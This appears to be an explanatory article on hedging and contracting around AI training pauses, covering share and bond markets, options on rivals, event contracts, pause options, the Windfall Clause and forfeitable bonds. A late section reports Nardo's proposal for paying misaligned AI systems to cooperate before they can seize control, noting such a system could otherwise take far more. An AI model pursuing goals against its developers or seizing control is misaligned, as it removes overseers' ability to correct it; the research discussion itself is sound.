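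Anthropic listed its shares in the same month that it decided to delay a training run by at least six weeks, but its share price would be a poor guide to the cost of the delay. On 23 November, options on the shares implied moves of about 6% a day, according to CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record*. A 3% fall, worth more than $30 billion, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement.

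Economists have measured how markets react to new models, though not to pauses. The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) covers 30 release dates from four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia moved systematically around those dates. A worker who held Nvidia shares to hedge against displacement by better models could not have relied on a gain when one was released.

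### AI shares as partial insurance

Investors might still want AI shares for protection against a much larger shock. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline, and he lists several remaining flaws.

The model has a typical household, which lives mainly on wages and can buy public shares, and a group of AI owners, who hold private firms that the household can't invest in. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. If one happens, total output rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Public AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

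The value of an extra dollar depends on how poor the household is. In the model it is proportional to

c^(−γ),

where c is consumption and γ measures risk aversion. Chen sets γ at 4, so after a singularity an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times as much as before. Dividends from AI companies have also risen to 3.2 times their old level, while those from other companies have risen to only 1.2 times. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, and it will accept a high price for them.

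| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, $100 of AI shares pays an annual dividend of $3.77, while $100 of other shares pays $7.52. The difference works like an insurance premium. These figures come from an exact calculation. In the same case, the paper's simpler formula would price AI shares at about 76 times their annual dividend, because it leaves out the fall in their valuation after the first singularity.

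Useful amounts of this insurance are also expensive. If a singularity cut a worker's income by $15,000 a year, the worker would need about $181,000 of AI shares to replace it from dividends, because each $100 of shares would pay $8.29 a year more than before. The people most exposed to automation often have far less than that to invest.

Economists call a market incomplete when people can't buy protection against some of the risks they face. In the model, the household can't buy founders' stakes, private companies or firms that nobody has started yet. If it could buy all of these, its consumption would rise with output in a singularity, and the price gap between AI shares and others would shrink from 100% to about 4%.

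Anthropic's listing has made the real market a little more complete. The company sold shares worth about 7% of its value, before counting unexercised employee options. OpenAI's shares are still private, and could remain private when a hedge would be most useful. Sam Altman told employees that a faster takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could make delaying the listing advantageous, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO*.

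The risk of extinction makes AI shares a weaker hedge because nobody would receive dividends afterwards. If a singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the household gives the possible gains from it only 80% of the weight they would have without that risk. AI shares lose more value than other shares because more of their price depends on those gains.

The model gives one possible reason for high AI valuations. Another is that investors expect large profits. Chen's evidence is that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits either explanation.

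### When households would block AI

If people can't insure themselves against a singularity, they might prefer to stop one. In a second version of Chen's model, the singularity can also benefit the household. There is a 70% chance that the household's consumption more than doubles and a 30% chance that it falls by a quarter, which gives an average rise of 72%. With γ at 10, the household would still permanently give up 1% of its consumption to block AI.

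Chen's paper treats this as inefficient, because total output rises in both cases and the winners could compensate the losers. If the household could buy private AI shares, it would gain either way and would let development continue. A demand for a pause might therefore partly reflect a lack of insurance.

The example works only if the household is very cautious. With γ at 4, the value used for the share prices above, the same gamble is attractive. The good outcome is also odd, because the household gets all of the economy's consumption and the AI owners get none. Chen concedes that the formal result is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The paper assigns zero utility to extinction and negative utility to every living household, so the formula ranks extinction above survival.

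Taxes could replace some of the missing insurance. Suppose output grew tenfold but the household's share fell to a twentieth of its original level, halving the household's consumption. A 30% tax on the AI owners would raise that consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted 27% of the money. Developers could also promise to share their profits, but households would then depend on them to keep the promise.

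### Interest rates and the arrival of advanced AI

A person who expects advanced AI soon could also trade on interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains that AI's effect on share prices is hard to predict, because rapid growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them. Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise in both cases, because people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years or dead by then.

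A standard formula for the real rate is

r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ is impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ is risk aversion, as before. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, the authors' threshold for transformative AI, it would be 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add five points by itself.

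In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Someone who believed markets were wrong could short long-term inflation-linked bonds, which means borrowing bonds, selling them and buying them back later. If the real yield on a 20-year bond that pays only at maturity rose from 2% to 4%, its price would fall by about 32%. The short seller could profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, perhaps years before transformative AI arrived.

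That trade would have done badly around recent model releases. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size costs the short seller of a 20-year bond about 2%. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, so good news about AI progress moved rates against the trade.

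Economists disagree about why. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious response to a better AI model. Another possibility is that AI enriches people who save a lot, and they buy more bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces work by Howard Kung, James Paron and a colleague suggesting that good AI news improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates these explanations by finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download.

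Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that different kinds of growth affect saving differently. If growth brought a cure for ageing, people might save more now to afford it. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because money will matter to them only if they survive. Long-term rates seem to respond to AI news, but a hedger can't be confident which way they will move.

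### Calls on a rival's shares

A developer that pauses may lose business to competitors, so it could try to recover part of the loss by buying call options on their shares. In a hypothetical example, a developer called Tarn expects a six-month pause to cost it $500 million. Shares in its listed rival, Heron, trade at $100, and Tarn buys six-month calls on five million of them with a strike price of $100.

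Heron's shares trade actively, so dealers can price these calls by holding some of the shares, which they couldn't do with a test score. If the strike equals today's price S, and one ignores interest and dividends, the standard Black–Scholes formula reduces to

S × (2N(σ√T ÷ 2) − 1),

where σ is the yearly volatility, T is the time in years and N is the cumulative normal distribution. Anthropic's implied 6% a day is about 95% a year. If Heron were as volatile, a six-month call would cost about $26, and Tarn would pay $130 million for the position.

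| What happens | Cost of pausing | Gain or loss on the options | Total for Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn pauses and Heron rises to $140 | $500 million | Gain of $70 million | Loss of $430 million |
| Tarn pauses and Heron stays at $100 | $500 million | Loss of $130 million | Loss of $630 million |
| Both pause, and Heron falls to $70 | $200 million | Loss of $130 million | Loss of $330 million |
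| Tarn breaks its promise and Heron rises to $115 | Nothing | Loss of $55 million | Loss of $55 million |

Tarn could reduce the premium by selling calls with a strike of $140 at about $15 each, bringing the cost of the whole position to about $55 million. The position would still pay $200 million if Heron reached $140, leaving Tarn with a loss of $355 million, but Tarn would give up any gains above that price.

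The calls also give Tarn some reason to keep its promise. In the table, they pay $200 million before the premium if Tarn pauses and Heron rises to $140, but only $75 million if Tarn keeps training. That $125 million difference lowers the bond needed to make pausing cheaper from more than $500 million to just over $375 million. This depends on Heron's shares reacting to the pause, which the evidence on model releases does not guarantee.

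### Obstacles to the trade

Tarn can buy exchange-traded calls only on companies with listed shares, which now include Anthropic. About 500,000 option contracts on Anthropic's shares traded by 3 p.m. on the first day. Tarn's position would need only 50,000, since each contract normally covers 100 shares. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Google's AI business trades only as part of Alphabet, and SpaceX combines AI with rockets, so calls on either company would carry a lot of basis risk.

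Inside information is harder to deal with. Tarn will often know before anyone else that it is about to pause. An employee who bought Heron calls on that knowledge could be accused of misusing an employer's information, just like one who bet on event contracts. Tarn would be using its own information, but buying just before the announcement would still invite an investigation, especially if Tarn had confidential information from Heron or a shared evaluator. Tarn could instead buy a fixed number of calls every six months and publish the schedule. That would cost about $260 million a year at these prices, whether or not Tarn paused.

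Competition law may also limit the size of the hedge. US antitrust law restricts purchases of a rival's shares that may substantially lessen competition. Calls on five million shares would cover a tiny fraction of Anthropic's roughly 13 billion outstanding shares. But if the largest developers held enough calls to cover a long pause, each would profit from the others' success and have less reason to compete on price. Regulators might object even if the calls settled in cash and carried no voting rights.

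Google already has something like this hedge. Its stake of about 9% in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. If Google slowed its own development and Anthropic's value rose by $100 billion as a result, Google would recover about $9 billion. The stake could also weaken Google's interest in an industry-wide pause, which might lower Anthropic's value. Tarn would face a similar conflict, because a pause by every developer could leave its calls worthless.

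Long pauses are the most expensive to hedge. With volatility at 95%, a one-year call on Heron costs about $37 and a two-year call about $50, half the share price. Volatility may fall as a newly listed company matures, and at 40% the two-year call would cost about $22. Even then, Heron's shares would have to rise by more than a fifth before Tarn made any money.

### Event contracts on pauses and moratoriums

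A contract on the pause itself would avoid the uncertainty about how a rival's shares would react. Kalshi lists one that pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 2027. The contract is settled using The New York Times, and people with inside information may not trade it, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. Its price was 13 cents in June 2026. OpenAI's September pause seems to meet the condition.

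The market was far too small to hedge with. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* had $4 of trading in 24 hours and about $5,000 in total. The software firm from the first example would lose $2 million if its supplier paused. To cover that loss at 13 cents a share, it would have had to spend $260,000, about 52 times the market's total trading to date. The contract also covers four companies, so a firm waiting for Anthropic's next model could collect because OpenAI paused and then have no cover left when Anthropic did.

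A contract on a legal moratorium had attracted more money, but still very little. It pays if a law suspending approvals for new AI data centres anywhere in the United States passes by the end of 2026. In June, Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* showed total trading of $38,162 by 260 traders, or about $147 each. A construction company could easily lose more than that total from a delay at one site.

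### Why nobody can insure against extinction

None of these contracts can compensate anyone if AI kills everybody. The buyer would not be there to collect, and neither would the heirs, the seller or the bank. The price of a future payment can be written as

price = E[M × Y],

where Y is the payment, M is how much investors today value a dollar in that future, and E means the average over all possible futures. Andrews and Farboodi set M to zero after extinction, on the assumption that people don't value money that nobody will be alive to spend. A contract that promised $1 trillion after extinction would therefore be worth nothing, even if the chance of extinction were 5%. Anyone could sell it safely, since no buyer would ever make a claim.

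A contract can pay out before a disaster, when warning signs appear or investors become frightened. A short seller of bonds might make a fortune in the years before the disaster. The money would compensate them only by letting them enjoy it beforehand, unless they used it to prevent the disaster.

Spending on prevention doesn't have this problem. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even with no value placed on future generations.

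## Option and forward contracts between developers and outside parties

Calls on a rival's shares can reduce what a pause costs Tarn, but an outside party that wants a say in whether Tarn pauses needs a contract with Tarn itself. Because the contract doesn't have to be standardised for an exchange, the two sides can negotiate whatever terms they like, such as a right to demand a pause or a share of future profits. But there is no clearing house to guarantee the contract, so each side relies on the other to perform, perhaps years later and in a very different economy.

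### Why these contracts have gaps

Lawyers call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side must do in every situation. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019), a guide to contract law for people planning agreements about advanced AI, describes a Californian who rented a neon sign before wartime rules restricted lighting at night. The rules made the sign useless to him, and he would surely have signed a different contract had he foreseen them.

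People leave gaps in contracts partly because negotiating takes time and legal fees, and because a proud seller may take offence at terms that assume bad faith. They also tend to overlook bad outcomes, and they may doubt that a court could apply a precise term. In an example O'Keefe borrows, the ideal contract would excuse a seller whose costs rose by more than 127%, but that term is of little use if a court can't measure the seller's costs.

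Advanced AI makes the problem worse. O'Keefe thinks agreements about it face three difficulties at once. The parties may not know which of several foreseeable outcomes will occur, though they can plan for each. They may not know what outcomes are possible. And even if they know what will happen, they may not know how to prepare for it. A contract with Tarn can easily say what happens if its model solves 59 or 60 of the evaluator's tasks. It is much harder to write terms for the case where Tarn no longer trains separate models, or where its AI systems run the training themselves.

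O'Keefe proposes leaving some decisions until people know more, but agreeing now on who will make them and within what limits.

### A paid right to call a pause

An option contract is the simplest way to postpone a decision. Suppose a landowner offers to sell a field for $5,000 at any time in the next thirty days. Ordinarily, the owner could withdraw the offer before the buyer accepted. If the buyer pays $100 for a promise to keep it open, the owner can't withdraw it, and the buyer has thirty days to find out whether the field is worth buying.

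Most development commitments resemble the offer without the $100. Nobody had bought a right to Anthropic's pause pledge, and the company could drop it.

Suppose a foundation called Alder buys the right to require one six-month pause from Tarn at any time in the next three years. Alder thinks there is a 30% chance that Tarn's models will become dangerous enough for a pause to be worth $1 billion to the public, and that otherwise a pause would be worth nothing. Pausing costs Tarn $500 million, as before. If the two had to decide today, they should reject the pause, because its average benefit of $300 million is less than its cost. With the option, Alder can wait for test results and call a pause only if the models prove dangerous. The average benefit is still $300 million, but the average cost falls to $150 million.

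This assumes that the tests give the right answer in time. If they missed half of the dangerous cases, the average benefit and cost would both halve.

Alder and Tarn also have to agree on a price. If C is the cost of the pause, K is the strike price that Alder pays when it calls one, and p is the chance that it will, Tarn needs a premium of at least

p × (C − K).

With a strike price of $300 million, the premium is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million. It would be $150 million with no strike price and zero with a strike price of $500 million. Katz (2004), in *The Option Element in Contracting*, explains that such combinations of premium and strike price can be close substitutes but give people different incentives. Alder might call a pause on weak evidence if doing so were free, but if it cost $500 million, Alder might not have the money when a pause was needed.

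A premium also helps make an option enforceable, because common-law courts traditionally refused to enforce an option if its holder had given nothing in return. Katz notes that US sales law lets a merchant bind itself to a free offer for no more than three months, and that courts apply an option's deadlines strictly. Alder could lose the right it had paid for if its notice arrived a day late.

Alder would also have to stay out of the markets for Tarn's event contracts and for shares in Tarn's rivals. Otherwise, it could buy call options on a rival such as Heron, order Tarn to pause, and profit if Heron's shares rose.

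### Settling the details later

An option's holder can only accept or reject terms written years earlier. By 2029, Tarn's models might solve all 100 tasks, as happened with FrontierMath, or the meaning of "training" might have changed. O'Keefe therefore recommends combining options with other tools.

One is a standard, a deliberately loose term that someone applies to the facts later. Alder's right might depend on whether a model poses "a serious risk of severe harm" instead of on the number 60. Courts enforce such terms only if they have criteria for applying them. In one case that O'Keefe describes, a court refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because no objective criteria existed. In another, a court upheld a duty to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because the publishing industry had standards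 for that. AI evaluation is closer to the first case, since Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that no standards existed for embedded evaluators. Alder would be wise to attach written criteria to the contract.

The parties can also promise to renegotiate, for example if the evaluator's test becomes too easy. But that promise may not lead to new terms, because some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate doesn't include a duty to agree. Bargaining power may also have shifted by then. If Tarn has become ten times larger, it can wait while Alder's three years run out. To offset this, O'Keefe suggests agreeing in advance that the stronger party will pay heavily if the talks fail.

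If they do fail, an outsider can decide. O'Keefe compares three ways to arrange this:

| Method | How it works | Use and drawback for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | A specialist gives a binding answer, with little chance of appeal | Quick on a technical question, but Alder must go to court or arbitration if Tarn ignores the answer |
| Dispute board | Usually three neutral experts, whom the parties choose at the start | The members already know the project, but both sides must pay for the board, and it can't enforce its own decisions |
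| Arbitration | A private tribunal hears the case under agreed rules | Courts can enforce its award directly, but the hearing may outlast the need for a pause |

A dispute board's decisions can bind both sides until a tribunal reviews them. This suits a pause because Tarn would have to stop while it contested the decision. Naming individual experts in the contract is risky because they may retire or develop a conflict of interest, so the parties can instead name a body to appoint them.

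Tarn might also claim that events had excused it from pausing. American courts release a party when an assumption both sides shared fails and makes performance impracticable, but higher costs alone are rarely enough. In an example O'Keefe takes from a standard legal reference work, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran, and the Suez Canal then closes. This lengthens the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000, but the shipowner must still complete it at the agreed price. A rival's new model would probably not excuse Tarn either, even if it made the pause far more expensive. A government order to keep training might, and the contract should specify who bears that risk.

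### Paying instead of pausing

If Tarn refuses to pause, Alder can sue. The usual remedy is money, which gives Tarn an option of its own. Katz credits the idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't keep it. In Katz's terms, anyone who makes an enforceable promise holds a call option to buy their way out of it, with a strike price equal to the damages a court would award.

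That price may be too low for Alder. Pausing would cost Tarn $200 million even after Alder's payment. A court would try to compensate Alder only for its own loss, which might be little more than the $60 million premium, because the danger from further training falls mainly on the public. In that case, Tarn would save about $140 million by breaking the contract.

Alder could ask for a clause that fixes damages at $250 million. But common-law courts won't enforce a sum that exceeds a fair estimate of the injured party's loss, because they regard it as a penalty. This rule is a serious obstacle to commitments whose main beneficiaries are not parties to the contract.

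Contracts framed as options can escape the penalty rule. In a take-or-pay contract, common in the gas industry, a buyer agrees either to take a certain quantity of gas or to pay for it anyway. A buyer who pays without taking the gas has kept its promise, so there is no breach and the penalty rule doesn't apply. Katz cites a Pennsylvania court that accepted this reasoning in 1983.

The drafting therefore matters a great deal. Here are two versions of Tarn's promise:

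1. Tarn will pause within fourteen days of Alder's notice. If it does not, it will pay $250 million in damages.
2. Within fourteen days of Alder's notice, Tarn will either pause or pay Alder $250 million for the right to continue training.

The sums are identical, but a court is more likely to strike out the payment in the first version as a penalty. A victim of a breach normally has to take reasonable steps to limit its losses, but Alder wouldn't have to under the second version, because the other side would merely have chosen to pay.

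In exchange for this protection, Alder gets a weaker promise. Under the second version, Tarn can keep training after a warning and still truthfully say that it kept its contract. Alder would also find it hard to seek a court order for the pause, because Tarn never promised to pause in all circumstances. If Alder mainly wants the pause, it might prefer the first version with a term asking for a court order, and accept that the court may refuse.

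Calling the fee an "option" doesn't guarantee that a court will enforce it either. Katz asks how the law should treat large deposits that people label as options only to avoid the penalty rule. He would relax the rule for commercially sophisticated parties who are dividing up risk in a volatile market, and he cites a New York case in which a court let a developer of luxury flats keep a 25% deposit. Alder and Tarn are sophisticated, but a judge might still see the fee as a penalty. Katz also notes that US sales law limits how much of a deposit or performance bond a seller can keep after a breach, so a prepaid fee needs careful wording. He describes American law in 2004, and the law elsewhere may differ.

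### The Windfall Clause

A developer could also promise money to the public. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies commit to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The company fixes its obligation years ahead, as the seller in a forward does, but the clause never pays the company anything, and the company owes nothing unless profits reach a threshold.

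The proposed schedule works like income tax, with brackets that depend on profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

| Profit as a share of world output | The same bracket in dollars | Rate | Owed on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
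| 0.1% to 1% | $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $26.8 trillion | 50% | Nothing |

The company would owe $488.12 billion that year. It would keep at least half of any extra profit, so it would still have a reason to earn more.

The same schedule is a set of call options on profit. If P is the company's profit and G is gross world product, it owes

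0.01 × max(P − 0.001G, 0) + 0.19 × max(P − 0.01G, 0) + 0.30 × max(P − 0.1G, 0).

In the example, the three terms are $47.32 billion, $440.8 billion and zero, which add up to the same total. The strike prices rise with the world economy, so ordinary growth and inflation don't trigger the clause. A company that signs in effect sells these calls without collecting a premium.

Calls with such distant strikes should be cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues give their company a 1% chance of reaching that profit, assume it would then pay $488.12 billion every year forever, and discount at about 10% a year. They put the cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The estimate is quite sensitive to the discount rate. If payments start in 2060, the cost is about $1.1 billion at exactly 10%, and a rate of about 11% gives roughly their figure.

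The low expected cost also supports their legal argument. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million earlier that year, but the options were worth far less at the time. Similarly, a windfall promise could be a reasonable donation when a company makes it, even if the payout later proves enormous.

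Collecting the money is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that developers might exploit loopholes, use creative accounting or refuse to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post from a project on the clause's viability in common-law countries, argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the clause. Greenman, commenting on the same project, points out that a court might not believe that a single business unit would soon be worth more than 1% of GDP. If the developer broke the clause before the profits arrived, the court might award too little. Fixing the damages in the contract could help, but only if the court didn't strike the sum down as a penalty.

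### Would the clause make a race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to share the gains from AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether it would also make developers more careful. They add the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

Each company in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so choosing more safety always slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster in which every company gets 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a company minds a rival's victory, so losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

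When every company knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up. A leader who is only slightly ahead can't afford much caution, and the more the companies mind losing, the less it can afford.

Now suppose the winner must donate a share t of its profits, and d measures how much companies mind the money going to those causes. Since there is less to gain by winning, the model behaves as if e had shrunk to

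e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × d).

With a lead of 0.2, e at 0.5 and d at 0.4, the formulas give these results:

| Share of profits pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's average payoff | Loser's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The winner does best by pledging just enough to remove the danger. It gives away most of its profits but is much more likely to survive and keep the rest.

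Bova and colleagues find similar gains across much of the model. In their main example, with two companies that don't yet know who is ahead, the formula for the average risk of disaster gives about 23% without a clause. Both companies would gain by pledging all their windfall if d is at most about 0.4. They become more willing to sign when there are more competitors, when safety slows them down more, or when they care more about losing. Companies that learn their positions later usually still prefer the clause to having none, though the leader would like a weaker one.

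The result depends on every company signing. Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only when all competitors have joined, so a single developer could block it by not signing. Companies must also value the donations fairly highly and believe that a disaster would hurt the winner as much as everyone else.

Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible because companies have little reason to leave it during the race, but the winner has more reason to break it afterwards. In the 71% row, a winner that has avoided disaster receives 0.71 if it pays as promised and 1 if it keeps all the money. If the other companies expect it not to pay, they no longer expect compensation for losing, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls back to 40%. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might even gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, but their model doesn't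 include courts, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the winner is to pay.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

The uncertainty that makes contracts incomplete can also make them worth signing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people can make only before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. A homeowner can likewise insure against lightning only before it strikes. For example, two countries might not know which of them will dominate after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Both could be better off agreeing to share power than gambling on winning everything.

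Suppose each country values a share x of the world's resources at √x, so that the first half is worth much more to it than the second. If each had an even chance of getting everything, it would accept any guaranteed share above 25% instead. They could therefore agree on any split between 25–75 and 75–25. If one country's chance rose to 90%, it would insist on at least 81%, while the other would settle for anything above 1%. Once one country was certain to win, it would have no selfish reason to share.

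Forethought's shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, describes two other kinds of deal. People who don't mind risk could insure those who do against a future that turns out much poorer than expected. Or two people could trade influence so that each has more say if the moral view they care about turns out to be correct. Advanced AI might act as the referee.

Common-law courts typically won't enforce contracts over future income, so Forethought suggests that AI systems might arbitrate and enforce some of these deals. It would also add safeguards, because people could sign away an enormous amount before they understood what they were giving up. They would have to show that they understood the terms, they could stake only a limited part of their future resources, and a deal could be voided if it was clearly misconceived when made.

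The most serious objection comes from a reader's comment under the shorter version: powerful parties often break deals they made when they were weaker. In the example, the country with a 90% chance has already started to regret a 50–50 agreement. AI-run enforcement would help only if the eventual winner couldn't switch it off or reprogram it.

### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers want to make contracts that benefit the AI systems themselves. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, considers systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended but that aren't yet powerful enough to take control. A developer might offer such a system a later reward for working safely and usefully for a few years. The system has no legal standing to sue if the developer doesn't pay.

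Nardo proposes that the developer instead sign separate contracts with several people whom the AI considers trustworthy. Each person publicly recommends that AI systems work for the developer, which gives the developer something in return and so helps make the contract binding. The developer promises to pay them if the AI behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably, and they promise the AI to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce their promise to the AI, but they could sue the developer for breach of contract.

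The main objection, which a commenter raised and Nardo accepts, is that the AI can't easily check whether the arrangement is real. The developer controls much of what the AI sees and could show it a forged contract. Nardo thinks forgery would be harder if the AI could browse the internet or hold video calls, but such access would also make the AI harder to monitor. Another commenter doubts that a court could settle a dispute before AI had taken over.

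The reward also has to be better than what the system could get without cooperating. A system that could seize far more than the developer offered would have little reason to cooperate, so Nardo limits the proposal to systems that can't.

### When one side outgrows the contract

All of these arrangements could fail if advanced AI makes one party far richer or stronger than it was when it signed. How much protection a contract gives depends on how far that change has gone.

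If the only change is that Tarn grows, setting the fee as a share of revenue can help. Under the second version of its contract with Alder, Tarn pauses because the net cost of pausing, $200 million, is less than the $250 million fee. Suppose that two years later its revenue has risen from $2.5 billion to $25 billion and a pause would cost $5 billion. After Alder's $300 million, the net cost is $4.7 billion, so Tarn would pay the $250 million fee and continue. A fee of 20% of annual revenue would have grown from $500 million to $5 billion, and pausing would still be cheaper. The Windfall Clause similarly ties its brackets to world output to keep them up to date.

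A larger fee gives Tarn more reason to resist paying it. A company that owes $488 billion a year could spend hundreds of billions on lawyers, moving its profits elsewhere or lobbying for a law that cancels the debt, and still save money. Few charities could match that spending. A court could still seize assets within its reach, but the company would have had years to move them.

Contract clauses would not help against a developer or government that became strong enough to ignore courts, because arbitration awards, damages and court orders all rely on a state that can enforce them against the loser.

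This favours contracts that fall due early. Tarn will probably still need banks, customers, chip suppliers and a functioning legal system for the next three years, so Alder's right to call a pause is more dependable than a share of profits in 2060. Alder would be safer if a third party already held Tarn's $250 million when Alder gave notice.

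## Bonds that a developer forfeits if it breaks a commitment

If Tarn refuses to pause, Alder still has to win its case and collect the money. With a forfeitable bond, Tarn hands over money or a guarantee in advance and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. Builders, mining companies and oil producers routinely post such bonds. By early December 2026, no AI developer was known to have posted one on a development commitment, so the bond on Tarn's promise below is hypothetical.

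### Who deposits, who holds and who decides

Suppose Tarn deposits $5 billion with a bank as trustee. The bond covers Tarn's promise to pause if its newest model crosses the evaluator's threshold. Tarn breaches the promise if it trains a more capable model after the fourteen-day deadline to stop and before the six-month pause ends.

The evaluator counts the tasks and reports any sign of forbidden training. A panel of three arbitrators then decides whether Tarn broke its promise, and the trustee follows the panel's ruling. This takes longer than letting the evaluator decide, but an evaluator that both accused and judged Tarn would have enormous power over a company whose cooperation it needs.

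Who receives the forfeited money affects how people behave. If Alder received it, it would gain $5 billion from a finding of breach and might press weak cases. A rival would have an even stronger motive to do so. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents (software that acts on someone's behalf), avoids this problem by having the deployer's bond "burned" after verified harm, so nobody collects it. Tarn's money could instead go to a research fund that plays no part in the proceedings.

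It may still be worth paying a small share to whoever exposes the breach. At 1%, a Tarn employee with proof would receive $50 million. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the economist Robin Hanson's idea of rewarding people who catch offenders. It points out that offenders could turn themselves in and so pay the fine to themselves. Tarn could similarly have an accomplice claim the reward, but at 1% it would recover very little.

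The trustee also needs to know when to give the money back. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a much larger deposit, which the United States would forfeit if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They identify three difficulties. The depositor can wait for its refund and then break the promise. A sum that looks large today may be trivial to a country that advanced AI has made far richer. And a country with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force.

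To address the first difficulty, they suggest depositing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Tarn could do something similar, but a notice period would be simpler. Tarn could withdraw its promise at any time, but the deposit would stay tied to the original wording for another year. Anthropic's pause pledge had no such notice period.

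### Cash, a guarantee or shares

Tarn could post the bond in three ways. The 6% and 1% rates here are assumptions.

| Form of bond | What Tarn provides | Yearly cost of a $5 billion bond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | $5 billion | $300 million, if tying up cash costs 6% after interest | Only a rich developer can afford it |
| Surety bond | A guarantee from a financial company | $50 million, at a fee of 1% | The surety may refuse cover or contest the claim |
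| Locked shares | New Tarn shares worth $5 billion | Little, unless Tarn forfeits them | Their value may fall when the breach comes to light |

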